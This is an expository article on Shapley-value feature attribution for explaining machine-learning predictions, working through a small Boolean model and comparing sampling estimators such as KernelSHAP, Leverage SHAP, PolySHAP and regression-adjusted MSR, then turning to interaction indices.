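# Shapley sampling, higher-order attribution and influence decomposition

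## Features, coalitions and the Shapley value

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring each input, or feature, according to how much the output depends on it. Features may be the columns of a table (a patient's age, a passenger's cabin class), the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Global attribution covers a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while local attribution, the subject here, covers a single prediction. Higher-order attribution also scores groups of features, since a model's output often depends on combinations of them. Influence decomposition, a related technique, counts how many features someone must change together before a classifier's decision changes.

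*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a small example of attribution using the passenger records of the Titanic. A passenger's prior chance of survival is 32%, and a naive Bayes classifier gives one particular passenger 67%. According to the scores, the increase is due to her being a woman, while her third-class ticket and, slightly, her being an adult count against her. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent of one another once the outcome is known, so the logarithm of its formula splits into one term per feature, and the scores can be read directly from these terms. A neural network does not split up in this way, so an analyst who wants scores for any type of model has to alter the input and observe the output.

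### Removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that work by removing some features from the model and recording what happens. Most models accept only complete inputs, so the removed values have to be replaced. Some methods use zero, others use a default such as a grey pixel, and others average the model's output over many values drawn from a distribution. Any of these can produce an input that makes no sense. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, give the example of a medical-records classifier receiving the record of a pregnant man.

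Given a choice of replacement values, the model and one input define a function on sets of features. Let N = {1, ..., n} be the set of all features. A coalition S is a subset of N whose features keep their original values while the others are replaced. The value function v(S) is the model's output on that mixed input, so v(N) is the ordinary prediction and v(∅) is the output when every feature is replaced. For a classifier, the output might be the probability of one class, its log-odds, or 1 if the model picks the class of interest and 0 otherwise. With fixed replacement values, computing v(S) for one coalition takes one model call, meaning one evaluation of the model on one altered input. Averaging over replacement values takes more calls.

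A model with three binary features is enough to show most of what follows. Let

f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3),

take the input (1,1,1), and replace removed features with 0. The model outputs 1 when x1 is present together with at least one of the other two. The value function then has eight entries:

| Coalition S | Input the model receives | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 0 |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | 0 |
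| {3} | (0,0,1) | 0 |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | 1 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 1 |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 1 |

### Why one feature at a time is not enough

The simplest way to use v is to remove each feature by itself and record the drop, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which takes only n altered inputs. In the example, removing x1 leaves the coalition {2,3}, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing x2 leaves {1,3} and removing x3 leaves {1,2}, and the output stays at 1 in both cases. The scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0. Removing x2 and x3 together lowers the output to 0, so their zero scores wrongly suggest that both are irrelevant. Checking the total would not reveal this mistake, because the three scores add up to 1, the whole output.

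The problem here is that the two features are redundant, so removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of asking a person who knows Boolean logic for the result of (1 OR 1). The answer is one, and it is still one if the first value is hidden. The first value therefore seems irrelevant, and by symmetry so does the second, which would mean that neither value affected the result. Such redundancy is common in natural language. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in work done mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describe a classifier that recognises French. If one word of a long sentence is replaced with an English word, the classifier still classifies the sentence as French with very high probability, but replacing all the words changes the output a great deal.

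Removing one feature at a time also obscures joint effects, where a feature matters only in combination with others. Compare two models on the input (1,1), again with 0 as the replacement, where one computes x1 + x2 and the other x1 AND x2. Removing either feature lowers the output of either model by 1, so both models give each feature a score of 1. But in the sum, each feature adds 1 regardless of the other, while in the AND, neither adds anything alone, and the scores total 2 although the output is 1. The sign of a feature's effect can also depend on the rest of the input. MacLeod and colleagues point out that with exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, changing the second input lowers the output at (1,0) and raises it at (0,0).

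An analyst could instead start with every feature removed and restore each one alone, which gives the score v({i}) − v(∅). This does worse on the three-feature model, where all three scores are 0. Even x1 scores 0, because it has an effect only in combination with another feature. Covert and colleagues observe that single removal and single restoration each score a feature by its effect in one setting, and so neglect complex interactions.

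As a quick check for interactions, MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing a set of components all at once and comparing the change with the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. For x2 and x3 the joint change is 1 and the sum is 0, so the two features interact. A match would be weaker evidence that features don't interact, since several interactions can cancel. With a larger set, the analyst can't tell from a mismatch alone which members are responsible. Finding out requires testing more coalitions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Each feature is either in or out, so n features give 2ⁿ coalitions. That is 8 for three features, 1,048,576 for twenty, and about 10¹⁵ for a fifty-word sentence with the words as features. At a thousand model calls a second, evaluating every coalition for the fifty-word sentence would take more than 35,000 years.

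### The Shapley value

Even an analyst who had all 2ⁿ numbers would need some way to boil them down to n scores. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups divide what they produce together, had a candidate long before machine learning needed one. In that theory the members of N are players, and v(S) is what the players in S can earn by themselves. Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule for dividing the proceeds in "A value for n-person games", which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* dates to 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko carried the idea over to individual predictions: the feature values are the players, and what they divide is the difference between the prediction and the output with no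 features known. (Game theorists require v(∅) = 0. Where a model's output on the empty coalition is something else, subtracting it from every v(S) restores the convention.)

The building block is the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Suppose the analyst starts from the empty coalition and adds the features one by one in some order, crediting each with its marginal contribution to those already there. The credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value φᵢ averages them over all n! orders:

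$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders } O}\big[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\big]$$

where Preᵢ(O) is the set of features that come before i in the order O. The three-feature model has six orders. In every one of them the output starts at 0 and jumps to 1 exactly once, and the feature that causes the jump takes the whole credit.

| Order | Output as the features enter | Feature that gets the credit |
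|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0, 1, 1 | x2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0, 1, 1 | x3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0, 1, 1 | x1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0, 0, 1 | x1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0, 1, 1 | x1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0, 0, 1 | x1 |

Feature x1 gets the credit in four of the six orders, and x2 and x3 get it in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Features x2 and x3 scored zero under single removal, but their Shapley values are positive because each changes the output when it is added after x1 and before its substitute.

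Many orders repeat the same comparison. In both x2, x3, x1 and x3, x2, x1, feature x1 joins the coalition {2,3}. Grouping the orders by the set that precedes i gives a second form of the same value. The |S| features of S can come first in |S|! arrangements, and the n − |S| − 1 features left over after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements, so

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

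Adding x2 changes the value only for the coalition {1}, which has weight 1!·1!/3! = 1/6. Adding x1 changes the value for {2} and {3}, which have weight 1/6 each, and for {2,3}, which has weight 2!·0!/3! = 1/3. These three weights sum to 2/3.

A coalition's weight in the Shapley value of feature i is the probability of selecting it in two steps. The first step selects a size from 0 to n − 1 with equal probability, and the second selects a coalition of that size, excluding i, with equal probability. Each size therefore has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among its coalitions. The empty coalition and the one containing every feature except i are the only coalitions of their sizes, so each has a weight of 1/n. Middle-sized coalitions are far more numerous, so each has a smaller weight.

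### The axioms

Averaging marginal contributions avoids problems that simpler averages can have. RISE, a method for explaining image classifiers, scores a feature by the mean output over random coalitions that include it. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, illustrate the problems with such means using a game where the three players earn 1, 2 and 4 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 3, 5 and 7, and all three together earn 8. The mean earnings of the coalitions that include each player are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to nearly twice the 8 available. Player 1 scores 4.25 despite adding exactly 1 to every coalition, and its score would rise if player 2 became more productive. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8 and give player 1 exactly what it adds.

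Four axioms rule out such results, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives 0.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its two scores.

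This sketch of the uniqueness proof follows Gevaert and Saeys. Take a game that is worth 1 to every coalition containing all of some set R and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside R change nothing, so they get 0. Players inside R are interchangeable, so by efficiency each gets 1/|R|. The same reasoning fixes the shares when the game is worth some other amount. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines the shares for all of them. The three-feature model is the game for {1,2} plus the game for {1,3} minus the game for {1,2,3}. Feature x1 therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and x2 gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

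It is debatable how strongly the axioms justify the Shapley value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain what the first three mean for an explanation: scores that are comparable across inputs and models, equal scores for equal influence, and no score without influence. They don't interpret additivity in this way, though the uniqueness proof relies heavily on it. Efficiency is also optional. The Banzhaf value, which game theorists developed to measure power in voting bodies, gives every coalition the same weight and satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity but not efficiency. On the three-feature model, its scores are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley values may depend on the use.

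The Shapley value is unique only for a given v, and the axioms don't determine which v to use. In the (1 OR 1) example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over both possible values of a hidden input. The expected result is 3/4 when neither input is known and 1 when either is known, so the two features share the remaining 1/4 and receive 1/8 each. If hidden inputs were replaced with 0 instead, the features would share an output of 1 and receive 1/2 each. Both pairs are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms. Gevaert and Saeys note that methods in the literature can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice, and the choice of v is one way this can happen.

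### Two questions about a prediction

The Shapley value is one measure of how much a feature contributes to a prediction on average over coalitions. Interaction indices extend this averaging to pairs and larger sets of features, scoring the joint effect of a group beyond the effects of its parts.

Or the person may be asking whether some change to a set of features alters the class. One set that works (a flipping set) is enough for a yes, however many other sets leave the class alone, while a no requires ruling out every change to every set. The natural procedure is therefore a search, which returns a flipping set, or the size of the smallest one, rather than a list of scores. In the three-feature model, a 1 can only be changed to a 0, so the table of eight values is enough to answer both questions. Where features can take many values, whoever asks the second question can also choose the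 new values, and may pick them because they change the class.

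## How coalitions are sampled to estimate Shapley values

On the three-feature model, x1 scores 1 under single removal and 0 under single restoration, and nothing in the model or the input makes either setting the right one. The best argument for averaging starts from this problem. The Shapley value averages over every setting, so it reflects both the redundancy that appears when a feature's substitutes are absent and the joint effects that appear when its partners are present.

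Averaging also reduces the effect of odd model outputs. A fifty-word sentence has more than a hundred trillion coalitions of 25 words, so a model's odd response to one senseless mixture of that size barely changes a score. Averages are also easy to estimate by sampling. The error of a sampled Shapley value depends on the number of draws and on how much the contributions vary, but not directly on the total number of coalitions, 2ⁿ. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

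### Why exact values are out of reach

An analyst who can only query the model must evaluate all 2ⁿ coalitions to compute exact Shapley values. The value v(S) of every coalition S enters the formula for φᵢ with a nonzero coefficient, which is positive if S contains i and negative if it doesn't. If the analyst skips even one coalition, its value could be anything, so φᵢ is undetermined.

Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even when the model's formula is known. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) cites a 1994 proof by Deng and Papadimitriou that exact computation is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, a problem with no known fast general algorithm. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) states that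 estimating the values to within a fixed percentage is also NP-hard.

To see why, suppose a model computes g AND z, where g is any logical formula that is false when all its variables are false and z is an extra feature. Adding z to a coalition S raises the output by 1 if S satisfies g and by 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of z is therefore positive if g has a solution and zero if it has none. An estimate guaranteed to lie within 50% of the true value would be zero exactly when g has no solution, so it would settle whether g has one.

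This obstacle disappears if the estimate only has to be within a fixed distance of the true value, such as 0.05. If g's only solution is one mid-sized coalition, random draws will almost certainly miss it, but z's score is so close to zero that zero is an accurate estimate. Some models, including linear models and decision trees, have fast exact algorithms, which researchers use to check the samplers.

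### Sampling orders

Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed permutation sampling in 2009. The method averages a feature's marginal contributions over m randomly drawn orders of the n features, rather than over all n! orders. The first s features of a random order are equally likely to be any of the C(n,s) coalitions of size s. Adding the features one at a time in a given order produces one coalition of each size.

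Each order takes only n − 1 new model calls, because all orders share the empty and full coalitions. Each new call is used to compute the marginal contributions of two features, the one that has just entered and the one that enters next. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) points out that in methods that average marginal contributions directly, each call informs at most two scores.

To estimate the Shapley value of a feature i, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010, 2014) draw a random feature order and a random replacement record together. Features before i in the order keep their original values, and those after it take their values from the record. They then call the model twice, once with the original value of i and once with the record's value, and the difference in output is one sampled contribution.

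For a fixed number of calls, drawing a new record with every new order gives a lower-variance estimate than averaging over many records for each order. Suppose the analyst uses m orders and r records per order. Let A be the variance of the contributions between orders and B the variance due to the records. The variance of the estimate is then (A + B/r)/m, and the number of calls is proportional to C = mr. Substituting m = C/r gives a variance of (Ar + B)/C, which is smallest at r = 1.

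Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in 2016, estimates the same average by starting from the actual feature values and randomizing them. Sliwinski and colleagues describe QII as perturbing feature values and observing the effect on the classification. The analyst gives the features in a set T independent random values and records the change in a quantity of interest, such as the output for one person or the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. Features join the perturbed set in random order, and each feature's score is the average change it causes when it joins.

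For a single prediction, the value of the perturbed set T is v(N) − v(N∖T), where v averages over the random values. When feature i joins T, this value rises by what i would contribute to the coalition of features still unperturbed. Those features come after i in the order, so they come before i in the reversed order. Since an order and its reverse are equally likely, the average is again the Shapley value. As in permutation sampling, one call is used for two neighbouring features.

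### How many orders are enough

Suppose the model outputs a probability, so that every contribution lies between −1 and 1. Let X₁, ..., Xₘ be the contributions of feature i in m independent orders, each with mean φᵢ, and let X̄ be their average. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of the summed errors gives

$$P(\bar X-\phi_i\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-\lambda m\varepsilon}\left(E\,e^{\lambda(X_1-\phi_i)}\right)^m$$

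Hoeffding's lemma says that for a variable between a and b, the expectation on the right is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8). Here b − a = 2, so this is exp(λ²/2), and the whole right-hand side is at most exp(m(λ²/2 − λε)). The best choice is λ = ε, which gives exp(−mε²/2). Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so the probability of missing by ε or more either way is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

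$$m\ge\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,952 orders. It doesn't depend on the number of features, although each order takes more calls when there are more features. For the fifty-word sentence, 2,952 orders take about 145,000 calls, or less than two and a half minutes at a thousand calls a second. Evaluating every coalition at that rate would take more than 35,000 years. The bound applies to one word's estimate at a time. To have all fifty estimates within 0.05 at once with 95% probability, the analyst can divide δ by 50, which raises the requirement to 6,081 orders.

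The bound holds for any model with such an output, so it is often loose. In the three-feature model, the contribution of x1 is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 2/9. The normal approximation gives 1.96² × (2/9)/0.05², or roughly 340 orders.

But an error of 0.05 may be far too large, because if fifty words share an output of 1, the average score is only 0.02. Reducing ε to 0.005 multiplies the number of orders by a hundred, and the run for the sentence then takes about four hours. The other samplers are designed to get more accuracy from the same number of calls.

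### Stratifying by coalition size

A feature's contribution often depends on how many other features are already in the coalition. Stratified sampling estimates the mean contribution separately for each coalition size and then averages the n means, which removes the error from drawing some sizes too often. In the three-feature model, x1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to every other coalition that lacks it, so one draw at each size gives the exact value, (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. For x2, only size 1 needs more than one draw, because x2 adds 1 to {1} and 0 to {3}.

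Coalition sizes whose contributions vary more should get more draws. For a fixed total, the best allocation is proportional to the standard deviation within each size, which the analyst has to estimate from early draws. The drawback is that each feature needs a separate mean for every coalition size. Fifty features with fifty possible sizes give 2,500 means, and sampling one contribution for each takes 5,000 calls if no calls overlap.

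Stratified SVARM, which Kolpaczki and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by averaging coalition values instead of contributions, as Pelegrina and colleagues explain. The mean contribution of feature i to coalitions of size s is the average value of the coalitions of size s + 1 that contain i, minus the average value of the coalitions of size s that don't. Evaluating any coalition S then updates one average for every feature, whether or not it belongs to S.

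Maximum sample reuse (MSR) applies the same idea without separate averages for each size. It draws coalitions from one distribution and multiplies each v(S) by its coefficient in the formula for φᵢ, divided by the probability of drawing S. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) explain in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that the variance of MSR depends on the squared outputs, while the variance of permutation sampling depends on squared differences between outputs, which are usually much smaller. If a model's output stays between 0.90 and 0.92 for every coalition, no contribution exceeds 0.02, but MSR estimates these small differences from large positive and negative terms that cancel only on average.

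### Drawing coalitions in pairs

Paired, or antithetic, sampling matches each sampled feature order with its reverse, or each sampled coalition S with its complement, the set of features not in S. The errors from the two draws then tend to go in opposite directions.

If a model's features interact only in pairs, averaging a feature's contributions in one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley value. Suppose feature i adds aᵢ by itself and a further aᵢⱼ whenever feature j is also present. Its contribution is aᵢ plus the terms aᵢⱼ for the features before it in the first order, and aᵢ plus the terms for the remaining features in the reverse order. The average is aᵢ + ½Σⱼaᵢⱼ, which is the Shapley value.

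The three-feature model also has a three-way interaction, so pairing leaves some error. The order x1, x2, x3 gives the credit to x2 and its reverse gives it to x1, so the pair averages (1/2, 1/2, 0). The other two pairs average (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1, 0, 0). For x1, the variance of a paired estimate is 1/18, half the 1/9 from two independent orders. For x2, pairing reduces the variance by only a fifth, from 5/72 to 1/18. A pair requires the same number of model calls as two independent orders.

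### Restricting coalitions to neighbours

In text and images, most interactions may be between features that are close together. L-Shapley and C-Shapley, which Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan introduced in 2019, rely on this assumption to avoid evaluating most coalitions. For each word, L-Shapley takes a window of k words on either side and keeps the words outside it replaced. It then computes the word's exact Shapley value within the window, using every coalition there without random sampling. With k = 2, the four neighbours form 16 coalitions, each evaluated with and without the word, so each word needs at most 32 model calls and a fifty-word sentence at most 1,600.

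C-Shapley keeps only unbroken runs of words that include the word in question. A five-word window centred on the word has nine such runs, and each requires one model call with the word and one without it. Neighbouring words can share calls when their runs coincide. A run of u words that doesn't reach the end of the sentence has weight 2/(u(u + 1)(u + 2)), which is 1/3 for the word alone and 1/12 for each two-word run.

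This weight is the probability that, in a random order, the rest of the run comes before the word and the two words bordering the run come after it. Of the (u + 2)! orders of these words, (u − 1)!·2! satisfy this condition. The weights thus follow from the Shapley value if distant words have no joint effect. If they do, more calls don't reduce the error. With k = 2, neither method can detect that "not" reverses the effect of an adjective five words later, and only a wider window would help.

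### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats estimation as a regression problem. It looks for scores φ₁, ..., φₙ such that adding up the scores of the features in a coalition predicts the coalition's value as closely as possible. With every coalition available, it would minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\ne N} w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

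on the condition that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). The minimiser is exactly the Shapley value. This supplies another argument for averaging: with these weights, no other n scores with the same total give a better additive approximation to the model.

The three-feature model is small enough to check by hand. All six coalitions have weight 1/3, so the weights don't affect the minimum. By symmetry, x2 and x3 have the same score t, and x1 gets 1 − 2t. The six squared errors add up to (1 − 2t)² + 8t², or 1 − 4t + 12t². This is smallest at t = 1/6, which gives the familiar scores of 2/3 for x1 and 1/6 each for x2 and x3.

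KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to w and fits the regression only to those. Each draw counts equally in the fit because the sampling probabilities already reflect the weights. Each call gives an equation containing the scores of all the coalition's members, and the condition on the total links these to the scores of the remaining features, so one call informs every score. The estimate is somewhat biased in small samples. Covert and Lee devised an unbiased version in 2021 but found that it performed worse.

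For n = 4, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The table also shows the sampling probabilities of Leverage SHAP, a later variant.

| Size s | Coalitions of that size | Weight w of each | Chance that KernelSHAP draws the size | Chance that Leverage SHAP draws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 4/11 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/11 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 4/11 | 1/3 |

KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions, and the imbalance grows with the number of features. With fifty features, about 23% of its draws contain either one feature or all but one. There are only 100 such coalitions, so a large sample drawn with replacement repeats them often. The SHAP library therefore evaluates every coalition of a given size when the evaluation budget is large enough. It also draws coalitions in complementary pairs.

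### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter describe KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities as a heuristic and replace them with leverage scores, a standard tool for choosing which rows of a large regression to sample. A row's leverage score measures how much the fit depends on that row because other rows can't replace it. Computing the scores directly would mean going through all 2ⁿ rows, but they proved that in KernelSHAP's regression, a coalition of size s has a score of 1/C(n,s). The sampler can therefore pick a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then pick a random coalition of that size.

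Leverage SHAP also includes the complement of each sampled coalition and avoids repeats. The regression still uses the weights w, but divides each by the probability of including its coalition, so the new sampling scheme doesn't change what the regression estimates.

The method needs on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) calls to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, scores whose weighted squared error over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The squared distance between the estimated and true Shapley values is then at most εγ times the squared length of the true vector. The factor γ measures how badly the best additive approximation fits the model. It is 0 for an additive model and 2 for the three-feature model, and Musco and Witter found that errors grow with γ in practice. This theorem is an approximation guarantee for a regression estimator, although Pelegrina and colleagues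 write that they know of none for estimators of this kind. Musco and Witter report that Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well.

In Musco and Witter's experiments on sample size, pairing alone reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting. Their leverage-score theorem covers paired sampling but doesn't explain a gain of that size.

### PolySHAP and the effect of pairing

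The explanation came in January 2026 with PolySHAP, in which Fumagalli and colleagues extend KernelSHAP from an additive fit to a polynomial one. A second-order fit has a coefficient for each feature and each pair of features, a third-order fit adds triples, and so on. A pair's coefficient counts only when both features are present. To turn the fit into Shapley values, PolySHAP splits each coefficient equally among the features it covers, so that

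$$\phi_i=c_i+\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge 2}\frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

where c_T is the coefficient of the set T. This is the same equal split as in the uniqueness proof for the Shapley value.

Fumagalli and colleagues proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a second-order PolySHAP fit on the same pairs, if there are enough calls to determine the second-order fit. For 50 features, KernelSHAP fits 50 coefficients, while the second-order fit has 1,275.

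The first step of the proof is a general fact about nested regressions. Fitting the smaller model to the data gives the same result as fitting it to the predictions of the larger fitted model. It is therefore enough to know what an additive regression does with a product xⱼxₖ. The Shapley value splits it into ½xⱼ + ½xₖ, and the difference between the product and this split is

- 0 if both features are present,
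- 0 if both are absent,
- −½ if exactly one is present.

This difference is the same for a coalition and its complement. Once the total of the scores is fixed, any adjustment the regression can still make changes sign between the two. A coalition and its complement have equal weights, so the products of the difference and the adjustment cancel in every pair. No adjustment can therefore improve on the equal split, and the additive regression gives the Shapley value of the second-order fit.

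A triple doesn't behave this way, so third-order terms can still improve a paired estimate. In the experiments, paired third-order and fourth-order fits also gave identical answers, and Fumagalli and colleagues conjecture that every odd order matches the next even one. Higher-order fits have more coefficients, and a full fit needs more calls than coefficients. A third-order fit has 469 coefficients with 14 features and 171,801 with 101 features, so in the larger case the analyst can include only some of the triples.

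### How the samplers compare

Musco and Witter tested the regression samplers on eight datasets with a budget of 10n calls. They explained tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute, and measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true Shapley vectors, divided by the squared length of the true vector. On the Communities and Crime dataset, the mean error was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.0231 for the SHAP library's optimised version and 0.0139 for Leverage SHAP. An error of 0.0139 corresponds to a typical distance of about 12% of the true vector's length.

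The advantage of Leverage SHAP over the optimised version varied widely by dataset. Its error was about a twelfth as large on California Housing (0.000249 against 0.00301), but about 70% as large on NHANES, a health survey (0.00505 against 0.00713). The two tied on Iris, where the budget exceeded the total number of coalitions.

Witter and colleagues ran a broader comparison at 40n calls that included their own method, Regression MSR. It fits a simpler model to a sample of coalition values, computes that model's exact Shapley values and uses MSR to estimate the Shapley values of the fit's errors. The two results can be added because Shapley values are additive. If the fit is good, the errors are small, which removes the main weakness of MSR. To avoid bias, Regression MSR splits the sample into ten parts and corrects each fit using only coalitions left out of that fit. Linear MSR uses an additive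 fit, and Tree MSR uses boosted decision trees.

The table gives the mean relative squared errors from this comparison, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Dataset | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Linear MSR | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 426 | 157 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 1.74 |
| Forest Fires | 23.3 | 6.95 | 7.87 | 5.54 | 2.94 |
| Real Estate | 0.00204 | 0.00230 | 0.00129 | 0.00199 | 0.00196 |
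| Bike Sharing | 587 | 281 | 191 | 220 | 62.0 |
| Breast Cancer | 107 | 230 | 97.3 | 103 | 31.4 |
| Independent (synthetic) | 27.4 | 15.0 | 7.89 | 9.54 | 7.06 |
| NHANES | 2.67 | 1.31 | 0.929 | 0.837 | 0.00333 |
| Communities and Crime | 10.3 | 9.15 | 6.45 | 5.92 | 2.58 |
| Mean | 148 | 87.6 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 13.5 |

Tree MSR has the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets. Its mean error is 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. These ratios depend heavily on Adult and Bike Sharing, which account for 86% of permutation sampling's total error. On the synthetic dataset, Tree MSR beats Leverage SHAP by only about a tenth. Linear MSR differs from Leverage SHAP only in its correction for bias, and its mean error is 17% higher, so removing the bias didn't improve accuracy here.

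Witter and colleagues explained random forests for datasets with 30 or more features, which suits Tree MSR because it fits trees. For the smaller datasets they explained neural networks, and Tree MSR's error on Adult was still about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, so the match between model and method can't be the only reason for its lower error. With few calls, however, the trees fit poorly, and Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP. The errors in this table and those at 10n calls come from different explained models, so comparing them doesn't show how much four times as many calls would reduce the error.

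Fumagalli and colleagues compared PolySHAP with these methods on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features, using up to 20,000 calls on each of 30 inputs. Third-order PolySHAP with paired sampling had the lowest error on several of the smaller tabular tasks and on Breast Cancer, which has 30 features. With 60 or more features, the gains were modest because the fit could include only a small share of the triples. Only tree-based Regression MSR had comparable results. It did poorly on a synthetic task with correlated groups of features, and Fumagalli and colleagues note that the tabular tasks favoured it because the models being explained were all tree models.

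Pelegrina and colleagues had more mixed results with SVAkADD, which also fits a model with interactions up to a chosen order. They proved that its first-, second- and third-order versions give exact Shapley values once every coalition has been evaluated, and Fumagalli and colleagues extended the proof to all orders. The third-order version approached the true values faster than KernelSHAP on four of six tasks with 9 to 14 features. Two of the six tasks involved explaining single predictions. KernelSHAP did better on the Titanic and Breast Cancer tasks until SVAkADD caught up at larger budgets. With very few calls, SVAkADD had larger errors than some other methods, and Pelegrina and colleagues conclude that no single method is best across tasks and budgets.

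## How Shapley values are extended to groups of features

Even exact Shapley values don't show which features work together. The three-feature model has Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and so does the additive model ⅔x1 + ⅙x2 + ⅙x3, in which no features interact. Removing x2 and x3 together lowers the additive model's output from 1 to 2/3, but it lowers the three-feature model's output to 0. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that individual Shapley values don't show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still take part in several interactions whose effects cancel.

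Game theorists met the same problem earlier. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Grabisch and Roubens observe that a player's value is an average over coalitions and doesn't explain why that average is large. Two players may earn little separately and a lot together, or the reverse. An interaction index gives such groups their own scores.

### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

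Most interaction indices start from the discrete derivative. For two features i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

This is how much the marginal contribution of i changes if j joins T first. It is positive when j makes i more useful and negative when j makes i less useful.

The discrete derivative can depend on T. For x2 and x3, it is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 at the empty coalition, because neither feature has any effect without x1. At T = {1} it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either feature is enough once x1 is present. Grabisch and Roubens start with the case T = ∅, which tests whether a pair's value exceeds the sum of its members' separate values. They then argue that an index should also consider what happens when the pair joins other coalitions. The three-feature model supports their argument, since the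 simple test misses the redundancy of x2 and x3.

For a larger group S, the discrete derivative adds and subtracts the values of all the ways in which part of S can join T:

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)$$

For a triple, this is the change in a pair's discrete derivative when the third feature joins.

The Möbius coefficient of S, a(S), is the discrete derivative at the empty coalition, Δ_S v(∅). It is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in S are present. Adding up the coefficients of all the subsets of a coalition gives back the coalition's value, so the coefficients contain the same information as v. In the three-feature model, a({1,2}) = 1, a({1,3}) = 1 and a({1,2,3}) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the others are 0. The model can therefore be written as

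f = x1x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3.

When all three features are present, the two pairs contribute 1 each, although the output is only 1. The triple's coefficient of −1 corrects the double counting.

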